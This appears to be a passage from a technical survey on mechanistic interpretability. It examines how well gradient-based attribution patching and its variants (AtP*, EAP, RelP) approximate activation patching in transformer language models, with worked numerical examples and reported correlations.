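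Unrelated prompts are a poor stand-in for the matched pairs used in circuit discovery, and the "mist" and "dust" example suggests that matched pairs are safer. But this may not hold for more capable models. In the larger Qwen2 models, Janiak and colleagues found less difference between similar and dissimilar pairs. They suspect that better models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a small change of wording could cross a boundary.

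The output also crosses boundaries much less often than individual units switch. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (MLP units that each scale another unit's value) changed sign between two dissimilar prompts, while the output appeared to cross a single boundary. The number of units that switch along a path would therefore be a misleading measure of how nonlinear the output is.

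### What the plateaus surround

A few months earlier, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had found plateaus in GPT-2 small by pushing the last token's state at an early layer in random directions while keeping the vector's length fixed. The output distribution barely changed until the state had turned by about 40 degrees. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is flat near any base run, so this result is weaker evidence than their finding that there was no such plateau when they started from randomly generated vectors.

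They also reported that a push towards another real state changes the output sooner than a push in a random direction. This matters for patching, which always moves towards a real state. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result after follow-up work suggested the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active directions. These artificial activations had no plateaus like the ones around real activations. Plateaus therefore seem to surround the activations that a model produces itself, and attribution patching takes its gradient at one of those.

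*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, from a 2025 research fellowship, shows that in GPT-2 Large, interpolating at an earlier layer gives flatter plateaus and a sharper jump. Each further layer between the change and the measurement sharpens the curve a bit more. The MLP layers appear to be responsible, since holding their outputs constant during the interpolation removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. These experiments interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, to keep the vectors from becoming unusually short halfway, so the curves aren't exactly those of a patch segment.

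The dependence on depth helps explain why predictions were good at layer 10 of GPT-2 small despite the plateaus, since only one layer was left to sharpen the response. Janiak and colleagues also found a smoother curve in Qwen2-1.5B when they interpolated after layer 7 instead of layer 1, although it still had a clear jump in the middle.

The gradient estimate is accurate if the patch is small enough to stay on a plateau, because the output barely changes and the gradient is near zero. Patching a single head's output may often be this small a change. But suppose ten heads each move the state a tenth of the way from one prompt to the other, and the output jumps near the midpoint. Patching any one head has almost no effect, and attribution patching estimates each effect accurately. Patching all ten together changes the answer, but the sum of their scores would still be close to zero.

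### How much of the change does a raw gradient capture?

Research on factual recall has measured how far a gradient falls short. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model uses an approximately linear map to get from a subject to a fact about it, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. They mostly used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021.

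They computed the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the residual stream at the subject's last token, partway through the model. The Jacobian is a matrix containing the slope of each output entry with respect to each input entry. They averaged it over eight example subjects to get a matrix W, and averaged the corresponding offsets to get a vector b. For a new subject with state s, the predicted final state is Ws + b. This is the same first-order approximation as attribution patching, but it predicts a whole vector instead of one metric and uses an average slope instead of the slope in one base run.

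The matrix W was too flat. Hernandez and colleagues compared the real change in the final state between two subjects with the change that W predicted in the same direction:

| Relation | Real change divided by predicted change | Share of the change that W captures |
|---|---|---|
| Sport that a person plays | 2.5 | about 40% |
| Category that an object belongs to | 3.1 | about 33% |
| Capital of a country | 4.2 | about 24% |
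| Birthplace suggested by a name | 4.3 | about 23% |

To compensate, they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. They then checked how often the linear map and the full model gave the same first token of the answer. Averaged over 47 relations, the two agreed 43% of the time without rescaling and 59% with it. A multiplier of zero, which makes the map ignore the subject, still gave 17% agreement, because a fixed guess sometimes matches the model's.

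Hernandez and colleagues attribute the problem to layer normalisation, which removes most information about a vector's length, so a gradient can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. The plateaus suggest another possible reason. The Jacobians are computed at the states of real subjects, where the output may be relatively insensitive, while the steep part of the path lies between subjects.

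Many circuit methods use only the ranking of components, and underestimating every effect by the same factor would not change that ranking. But the factor differs between relations, and these measurements don't show whether it is the same for all the components involved in one relation. If it is 2.5 for one head and 4.3 for another, the second will rank too low.

### Facts that no linear map recovers

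Some relations were far from linear even after rescaling. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with GPT-J on more than half of the subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6% agreement, although GPT-J named many of them correctly. In most of the worst cases, the answers were names of people or companies. The map's performance also depended on the layer, and for the sport a person plays, it worked well from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly.

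Changing a subject's state was easier than predicting the answer. Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse of W to calculate what to add to one subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer. This worked 81% of the time, averaged over relations. They also had to increase the size of the edit, so the result supports the gradient's direction more than its size.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model. The linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time on the capitals of countries and 7.5% of the time on the fathers of famous people. Both figures are slightly inflated because they chose the layer and the multiplier on the same subjects that they scored. They explain that without the multiplier, the average output of the example subjects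 dominates, and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

To find out what makes a relation linear, Rohweder and colleagues computed Jacobians from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap, and checked how highly this general-purpose map ranked the model's answer to each specific question. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation-specific map worked. They conclude that how linearly a fact can be decoded depends largely on how prominently the subject's state already contains it. For example, the model's state for a country may already point to its capital, so the rest of the model mainly has to extract it.

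Agreement can also be high because many answers start with the same token. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and a linear map can match this without using any information about the person. Relations with few possible answers are also easier in general. Choosing the right token from the entire vocabulary is a stricter test than predicting one logit difference, so a low score does not prove that attribution patching would fail on that relation. The scores do show that the same model can be nearly linear for a swap of two countries and far from linear for a swap of two people.

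### Other things that "linear" can mean

Several other results describe language models as linear without showing that the metric is linear along a patch segment.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reproduces a model's output almost exactly with a set of matrices, for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The method keeps the nonlinear terms fixed at their values for one input. For example, the activation function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x) becomes multiplication by a constant once σ(x) is fixed. At x = 2 the constant is 0.881, which gives the correct output of 1.762. If x changes to −2, the true output falls by exactly 2, but the fixed constant predicts a fall of 3.52, and the ordinary gradient at x = 2 predicts 4.36. Golden has to compute new matrices for every input, so an accurate set for one run doesn't show how the output changes when the input does, which is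 what patching measures.

The residual stream is also linear in the sense that it is a sum of layer outputs. Hewitt points out in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this doesn't guarantee a linear response to interventions. If we add a vector to the stream after layer 5, the sum after layer 10 contains that vector, but layers 6 to 10 read a changed input, and their outputs are nonlinear functions of the vector we added. EAP can use one gradient for all the edges into a component because the stream is a sum, but the component may still respond nonlinearly.

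A linear map fitted from one layer's states to the next can also look better than it is. The next state contains a full copy of the current one, so if the layer adds little, a map that just copies that state fits well, even if it misses the small part that determines whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John". The map is also fitted to many tokens from many texts, so it describes average behaviour rather than the path between two particular prompts.

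A head's attention weights add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. The head's output is therefore generally not a sum of independent contributions from each token. But the gradient can still be accurate for a particular patch if the attention weights hardly change between the clean and corrupted runs, because the head's output is then close to linear in its value vectors.

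## Do gradient scores find the same components as patching?

Few researchers have measured the metric along a patch segment, but many have compared gradient and patching scores for the same components. These comparisons are indirect evidence about linearity. If the scores disagree, the metric must be curved along the segment, but it can also be curved when they agree.

Agreement between the two methods also depends on how a study measures it. Suppose that patching three heads changes the logit difference by 1, 2 and 3, and that attribution patching estimates 0.1, 0.2 and 3. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1, and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is 0.88, yet two of the three estimates are ten times too small. The estimates match the patching effects in size only if the curvature error is close to zero for each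 component, but for the ranks to match, it is enough that the errors are small compared with the gaps between effects. These gaps are wide if a few heads have much larger effects than the rest.

### Single heads and whole streams

Nanda made the first comparison of gradient and patching scores in early 2023, on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. In scatter plots, the two scores agreed closely for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They also agreed well for most whole-layer outputs, but not for the residual stream or the output of the first MLP layer. The gradient scores for heads were good enough to recover the broad outline of the IOI circuit, and even the poor residual-stream scores showed roughly where the information was.

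Nanda's explanation is that a gradient predicts a patch's effect well only if the patch is small relative to the residual stream. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a patch adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new length is √101, or about 10.05. The gradient treats the divisor as constant for a change at right angles, so its prediction is only 0.5% too large. If the patch adds a vector of length 10 instead, the new length is 14.1 and the prediction is 41% too large. A single head's output is usually small and, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, likely to be nearly at right angles to the rest of the stream, but neither can be expected of a patch to the whole stream.

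Nanda was surprised that residual-stream patches near the last layer didn't work almost perfectly, since so little computation remains. But Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez got good predictions after layer 10 of the same model on their prompts about capitals.

LayerNorm turned out not to be the main cause of attribution patching's error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without it. If LayerNorm were the main cause, attribution patching should work much better in these models. But when the researchers patched the residual stream before each layer, the gap between the gradient and patching scores was about the same in the original GPT-2 small, a version without LayerNorm and a control version with ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the change to the residual stream may still matter, because a large change also moves attention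 scores and MLP neurons further along their own nonlinear curves.

For the first MLP layer, Nanda suggests a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, the vector that represents each token at the model's input. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so the model has never needed to handle points between their embeddings. A straight line from one name to another may therefore pass through states that aren't meaningful inputs to later layers.

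Some of the disagreements between gradient scores and patching were useful. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which change where they attend and take over when a name mover head fails. Their nonlinear responses mostly cancel out over the full patch, so activation patching finds little effect. The gradient measures only the start of the patch, before the cancellation, and gives them high scores. These scores overestimate the patching effect, but they identify heads that a researcher studying the circuit would want to know about.

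### How many patches does it take to find the top components?

Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were individual MLP neurons in one set of experiments, and the query, key, value and output of each attention head in the other. In both sets, they counted the same neuron or head part at different token positions as separate components.

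Their measure is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components in order of estimated effect until all K components with the largest true effects have been found. With a perfect ranking, this takes K patches. If K is 10 and nine of the true top ten are among the first 12 estimates, but the last is in 400th place, finding nine takes 12 patches and finding all ten takes 400. The measure is therefore very sensitive to a single missed component but hardly affected by a few false positives.

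Three of the tests used a single pair of prompts each:

| Test | Clean prompt | Source of the patched values |
|---|---|---|
| City | Barcelona is the city, and the model must name the country | The same prompt with Beijing |
| IOI | Michael gives a drink to Jessica | Ashley gives a drink to Michael |
| Random | Text about a festival that might suffer | Unrelated text about rules and regulations |

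Two more tests averaged effects over many prompts. One used 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the other used prompts that should continue with "a" or "an". All the main experiments used the negative log probability of the right token as the metric. Kramár and colleagues point out that using the logit difference instead might have favoured attribution patching, because that metric is linear in the final logits.

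They compared attribution patching with brute force and with two methods that save forward passes without using gradients. Brute force patches components in random order, and on average must patch 91% of them to find all of the top ten. The block method patches components in groups, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects. Subsampling patches a different random set of components in each run, and estimates a component's effect as the average result of the runs that patched it minus the average of the runs that didn't. The block method and subsampling both rely on effects being roughly additive, since a group's effect is a poor guide to its members' effects if those cancel out or depend on one another.

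The alternatives did better than brute force, and attribution patching did much better than all of them. An improved version that corrects for two kinds of missed component did better still. Even so, finding every top component sometimes took far more patches than it would with a perfect ranking. It took fewer patches when Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of the top components, which shows that the improved version missed just a small minority of them.

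Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the random pair. Janiak and colleagues found that the output often jumps between unrelated prompts, but they moved the whole state of the last token. Kramár and colleagues patched one neuron or one part of a head at a time, which may leave the model well short of any jump. Their result suggests that a researcher doesn't need perfectly matched prompts to get a useful ranking, but it comes from one pair, which they chose so that the smallest model predicted both texts well.

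None of these experiments tested whether the estimates were the right size. Kramár and colleagues say so, and add that they didn't measure how common false positives are, because patching removes them. The results therefore support using attribution patching as a filter, but they don't show that the metric is close to linear.

### A limit on what the search has missed

A researcher who stops after the top 1,024 estimates can't know from the estimates alone whether a component further down the list has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues use subsampling to put a statistical limit on how large such a missed effect could be. They patch random sets of components and, for each component outside the top 1,024, calculate the difference between the average result when the set includes it and when it doesn't. They then use a t-test to find the largest true effect compatible with this difference.

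For example, suppose the runs that patch a neuron change the metric by 1.0 on average and the other runs change it by 0.8, so the neuron's estimated effect is 0.2. If the standard error is 0.05 and there are many runs, its true effect is below about 0.32 with 99% confidence. The limit for the whole search is the highest of these upper bounds among the components that the researcher didn't patch individually.

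In one example, the gradient scores had missed a large component, and the limit fell to its true size fairly early. In another, which used many prompt pairs, they had missed no large component, and the limit kept falling with more runs. The check also takes relatively little compute when there are many pairs, because each run can use a different pair. It used much less than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

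The check doesn't use gradients, so it won't miss a component because its gradient is flat, but it assumes that interactions are weak. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the estimate for a component is off by the share of components patched in each run multiplied by the sum of that component's interactions with the others. Patching a smaller share reduces this bias, but each component is then patched in fewer runs, so the researcher needs more runs.

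### Good circuits from inaccurate scores

Syed and colleagues instead asked whether EAP recovers the circuits that people had already found by hand. They compared it with ACDC, the slower algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output, patches each incoming edge and keeps those that change the metric enough. It then moves back to the components those edges come from and repeats.

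The comparison covered three tasks. Two used GPT-2 small. These were IOI and a greater-than task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. In the third, a four-layer attention-only model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For each method, Syed and colleagues varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the human-found circuit's edges the method kept against the share of other edges it kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, but on the other, ACDC did better when it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric.

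The gradient scores were not very accurate on the Python task, where Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 between the EAP scores and the true patching effects, or a correlation of about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for this, because the slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. A slope of 0.53 with a correlation of 0.52 means that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects how noisy the estimates were.

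The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outliers. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest EAP score and moved its value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large an increase. The other outliers followed similar curves, and all were edges from the embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. This is close to Nanda's explanation for the first MLP layer.

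EAP could do well with such noisy scores because the test only required it to rank the circuit's edges above the others. On IOI, only six edges outside the circuit had absolute scores above 0.25. The human-found circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a method can lose points for finding an edge that people missed.

Exact patching doesn't guarantee a better circuit either. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a method that patches every edge and ranks the edges by their true effects. This method found the best circuits for IOI in GPT-2, but not in Qwen-2.5, a newer model, or in InterpBench, whose models have known circuits. Exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. The other likely reason is that the effect of removing one edge doesn't always predict what happens when many are removed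 together. So we can't infer much about how closely a gradient matches a patch from the fact that EAP outperformed ACDC.

### When rank and size come apart

Which gradient method agrees better with patching can depend on whether agreement is measured by Pearson or rank correlation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares edge effects measured by patching with scores from EAP and from EAP-IG, the variant that averages gradients over inputs between clean and corrupted. The Pearson correlation with patching was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP. But EAP's ranking of the edges was closer to patching's. This can happen because a few edges with very large effects dominate a Pearson correlation, while a rank correlation gives as much weight to the thousands of edges near zero. Neither method consistently had the smaller total error, and the difference was tiny compared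 with the errors themselves.

Results can also differ sharply between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests attribution patching on the layers of two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For GR00T N1.7, the gradient and patching scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.097 and 0.251, even after the researchers excluded one type of input change that had worsened the agreement. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

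Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily correct the sizes of the scores. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that a component attribution patching misjudged on one set of prompts was usually misjudged in the same way on another. These errors don't cancel out in an average as random errors would. On a factual task in two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured the true effects of attention heads on some prompts and used the errors to correct the average scores on others, which removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages.

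They also found that the gradient estimates for many components err in the same direction on a single prompt. A shared error can change the ranking, because circuit methods usually rank components by absolute size. If two heads have true effects of 0.5 and −0.4 and both estimates are 0.2 too low, the estimates are 0.3 and −0.6, and the second head wrongly ranks first. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of neurons in each layer and added the median error to the estimates for the neurons they hadn't patched. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

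### Almost identical, or bound to fail?

Researchers disagreed about the accuracy of gradient scores in the comments on *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong post. The post presents a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, using gradients to decide which mechanisms matter for each input. One commenter had considered a similar method but gave up on it because gradients didn't seem accurate enough. An author replied that gradients had given much the same scores as removing the mechanisms one by one, though mostly in a small hand-built model, and that plain gradients would probably not be enough in larger models.

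Another commenter wrote more confidently that gradient scores, especially with integrated gradients, were "almost identical" to the scores from removing each component. They cited two plots for Mamba and their own experience with transformers. The first commenter replied that gradients must fail when a softmax is saturated, because everything that depends on the softmax then drops out of the score. This error would be serious because it would hide what the network has learned to do most reliably. The commenter was content with integrated gradients, but did not know how often saturation matters in modern language models.

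The Mamba plots come from *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). Mamba is a recurrent architecture, which processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested a 48-layer version with 370 million parameters on IOI prompts with three names. They scored the edges between layers with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set that still gave 85% accuracy. They then ran ACDC on this reduced graph and plotted the true effects it measured next to the gradient scores.

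The plots only weakly support the general claim. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report a correlation, and since ACDC started from the edges that the gradients had selected, the comparison can't reveal important edges that the gradients missed. The scores also averaged several gradients, so they don't show how well a single gradient would do. Most importantly, Mamba has no attention softmax, so although it has other nonlinear functions, results on Mamba can't show whether saturated attention makes gradients fail.

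The transformer experiments give each view some support. Nanda's results for attention heads fit the optimistic view, as does the finding that attribution patching ranks most of the important components in Pythia near the top. But on the city prompts in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large true effects and low estimates, often where the patch substantially changed the attention weights. Saturation would produce underestimates like these, which here occurred on an ordinary prompt. Plots of the gradient and patching scores can look almost identical even when the gradient scores miss a few such components, because each missed component appears only as one more score near zero among thousands.

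## Which parts of a transformer break the approximation?

Most of a transformer's computation consists of matrix multiplications and additions, which are linear. Nanda lists five nonlinear operations: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of those weights by value vectors, the activation functions of MLP neurons, layer normalisation, and the softmax on the final logits. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids the final softmax, so most of the error comes from the other four.

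The linear approximation most seriously underestimates the effects of patches that start in a saturated region, where a function is nearly flat, and end outside it. It usually overestimates the effects of patches that end in a saturated region, which worries Nanda less.

### Attention softmax

A head's attention is saturated when one token receives almost all of the weight, as in the sigmoid example where the gradient estimate was 44 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed some queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Saturation probably explains many of these misses too, since patching those queries and keys often changed an attention weight a lot.

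A query or key feeds directly into the softmax, so Kramár and colleagues compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. This query-key fix is one of the two changes that turn attribution patching (AtP) into their improved method, AtP\*. For a query, the new estimate is

Σₖ (Aₖ′ − Aₖ) · ∂M/∂Aₖ

where Aₖ is the attention weight on token k in the base run, and Aₖ′ is the weight on that token when the query comes from the source run and all the keys from the base run. The gradient is now the slope of the metric with respect to the attention weight, which does not pass through this softmax.

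Patching a query or key doesn't change the head's value vectors, so the head's output is a linear function of its attention weights. The fix therefore computes the change in this head's output exactly, and any remaining error comes from nonlinearity in later parts of the model. In the sigmoid example, where the metric was the attention weight itself, the fix would give the true change of −0.878.

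Keys take more work because every later token can attend to a key. The estimate for a key sums the expression above over all the queries that use it. Recomputing a full softmax for every pair of key and query would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that when one key changes, the weights on all the other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new key raises the first to 0.8. The other two must still be in the ratio 3 to 2 and now add up to 0.2, so they become 0.12 and 0.08. The method therefore calculates only one new weight for each pair, which takes time proportional to the square of the length. The fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

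The fix greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys on the city prompts, but it only applies to the softmax that a component feeds into directly. If a head in layer 5 changes a query in layer 9, the gradient for the layer 5 head still passes through the layer 9 softmax, and a saturated attention weight there can hide the head's effect. Kramár and colleagues describe a version that would recompute the softmax for edges into queries and keys, which covers this case but not a saturated softmax in a later layer.

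The direction of the patch also matters. On IOI, AtP\* ranked components notably less accurately for denoising than for noising. Saturation depends on the base run, so the two directions should differ somewhat, but Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this result.

### Layer normalisation

The nonlinear step in layer normalisation is the division of the residual stream by its length. Ignoring constants, it turns a stream v into v/|v|, so making v longer doesn't change the result. The gradient therefore removes any part of a patch that is parallel to v and divides the perpendicular part by |v|.

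This is correct for a tiny patch but can be badly wrong for a large one. Suppose the stream has two entries, the first favouring "John" and the second favouring "Mary", and the metric is the second entry minus the first after normalisation. The base stream is (1, 0) and the source stream is (0, 1), so patching moves the metric from −1 to 1, an effect of 2. The change in the stream is (−1, 1), but the gradient omits the (−1, 0) part because it is parallel to the base stream. The predicted normalised stream is therefore (1, 1), which adds the evidence for "Mary" without removing the evidence for "John", and the predicted effect is only 1.

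Patches to the whole residual stream often resemble this example, because the streams in the two runs tend to have similar lengths but can point in quite different directions. For two streams of equal length, the error in the normalised stream is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This error is 0.015 at 10 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. A single head's output is usually small and nearly at right angles to the stream, so the gradient discards little of it.

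Nanda suggests treating the normalising factor as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, this gives the correct stream of (0, 1) and the correct effect of 2, and it is exact for one normalisation whenever the two streams have the same length. But if a patch only lengthens the stream from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), normalisation cancels the change. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no effect, while the gradient with a constant factor predicts an increase of half.

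Kramár and colleagues compared the approximation with and without freezing the normalisation factor, using a toy model that consists of only one normalisation. Except in some unusual cases where the source stream has a very large norm, freezing the factor reduces the error when the angle between the streams is more than 60 degrees, and often increases it when the angle is smaller. They expect freezing to help with residual-stream patches but not with the small components they studied.

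Freezing the normalising factor can also cause a large error for single heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests this on direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's direct contribution to a logit using the normalising factor from the unmodified run. The paper compares this estimate with the exact direct effect, calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. Across 1,000 text sequences in GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

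The error can be this large because removing a head rescales everything else in the residual stream. Suppose the correct token's logit is 20 and a head contributes 0.2 to it. Removing the head takes away that 0.2, but if it also shortens the stream by 1%, normalisation raises the rest of the logit by about 0.2, and the two changes cancel. The error should be smaller for a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself and so changes less when rescaled. The ordinary gradient includes the rescaling to first order.

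### MLP activation functions

GPT-2's neurons use an activation function called GELU, defined as x · Φ(x), where Φ rises from 0 to 1 like a sigmoid. GELU is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs and nearly linear with slope 1 for large positive ones. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Its output rises by 0.845, from −0.004 to 0.841. But GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, so its slope at −3 is −0.012. Multiplied by the input change of 4, this gives a gradient estimate of −0.048, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

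This error disappears if the researcher scores the neuron's output instead of its input. The change of 0.845 is then calculated exactly from the two forward passes, and the gradient only approximates what happens after the neuron. Activation patching gives the same result either way, because replacing the neuron's input changes its output in the same way as replacing the output. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function for this reason.

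An earlier component that acts through this neuron does not benefit, because its gradient still contains the slope of −0.012. For edges into neurons, Kramár and colleagues propose the same kind of fix as for queries and keys: use the linear approximation to predict the neuron's new input, apply the activation function exactly, then multiply the change in the neuron's output by the gradient with respect to that output. This requires no extra multiplications if each neuron is a separate node. If a whole MLP layer is one node, the computation for each edge into it is multiplied by the number of neurons in the layer. However, edges into MLP layers are a small minority, since every attention head has three inputs.

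Correcting the estimate with the activation function's own curvature can make it worse. In the example, the second derivative of GELU at −3 is −0.031, so the correction adds ½ × (−0.031) × 4² = −0.25 to an estimate that was already too low. Zhang and Wang tested this kind of correction in real models and got errors of more than 750%, worse than with no correction. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

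Zhang and Wang conclude that repairs at a single operation, including AtP\*, are incomplete. AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature, so the 750% figure is not a measurement of AtP\*. But their result still suggests that much of the error arises later in the network, where the query-key fix makes no difference.

### Cancellation

Gradients can also miss a component when the linear approximation of every nonlinear function is only slightly wrong. A neuron's output reaches the logits directly through the residual stream, and it also changes what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect on the metric is 1.0 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small. This kind of cancellation happens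 when later components compensate for a change, as backup heads do.

Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, is the second change in AtP\*. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This has the same effect as holding the layer's output at its base value. The final score is

1/(L − 1) × Σₗ |estimate with layer l dropped|

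where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer makes its estimate zero.

Suppose the neuron above is in the first layer of a five-layer model, and its indirect effect runs entirely through layer 3. Dropping layer 1 gives 0, dropping layer 3 leaves only the direct effect of 1.0, and dropping any of the other three layers leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 3 × 0.01)/4, or about 0.26. This is higher than the true effect of 0.1, but it ranks the neuron high enough for someone to patch it. The boost is smaller in deeper models, because the one estimate without cancellation is averaged with more estimates that are near zero. With 36 layers, as in Pythia-12B, the score would be about 0.04, still nearly four times the original estimate.

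On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. To check whether cancellation was the reason, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For the three most significant neurons that GradDrop recovered, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median over all neurons was 0, because neurons at earlier tokens cannot directly affect the output at the final position. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median was 0.77.

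The first two ratios are good evidence for cancellation. If the total has the same sign as the direct effect, later layers cancelled about 81% of the direct effect in one case and 92% in the other. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so there was nothing for its indirect effects to cancel. It may have had two indirect effects that cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also separate if they pass through different layers.

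GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute. It is less useful for averages over many prompt pairs, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair often has a clear effect on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the query-key fix for a single prompt pair. Over many pairs, they recommend only the query-key fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They leave GradDrop out of the edge version, where the cancelling routes already appear as separate edges.

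### Replacing gradients with relevance

The fixes in AtP\* correct particular errors and leave the rest of the backward pass unchanged. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the rules of the backward pass throughout the network. Its method, relevance patching, is based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a prediction by dividing the output score among the parts of each layer, from the last layer back to the first. RelP multiplies the change in a component's value by an LRP coefficient instead of a gradient. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

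In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP's coefficients differ from gradients only because RelP treats the normalising factor in layer normalisation and Φ(x) in GELU as constants. In models with gated MLPs, where one unit's value multiplies another's, RelP also halves what passes back through the product. An LRP rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues did not use it in these experiments.

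The table shows the Pearson correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The tests used 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, with a logit difference as the metric.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
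| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The largest gains were for MLP outputs, perhaps partly because of a single layer, since a few outliers with large effects can greatly lower a Pearson correlation. Nanda had found that gradients worked badly only in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, and Jafari and colleagues' plots show the same problem there. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved on attribution patching but reached correlations of only 0.55 to 0.62.

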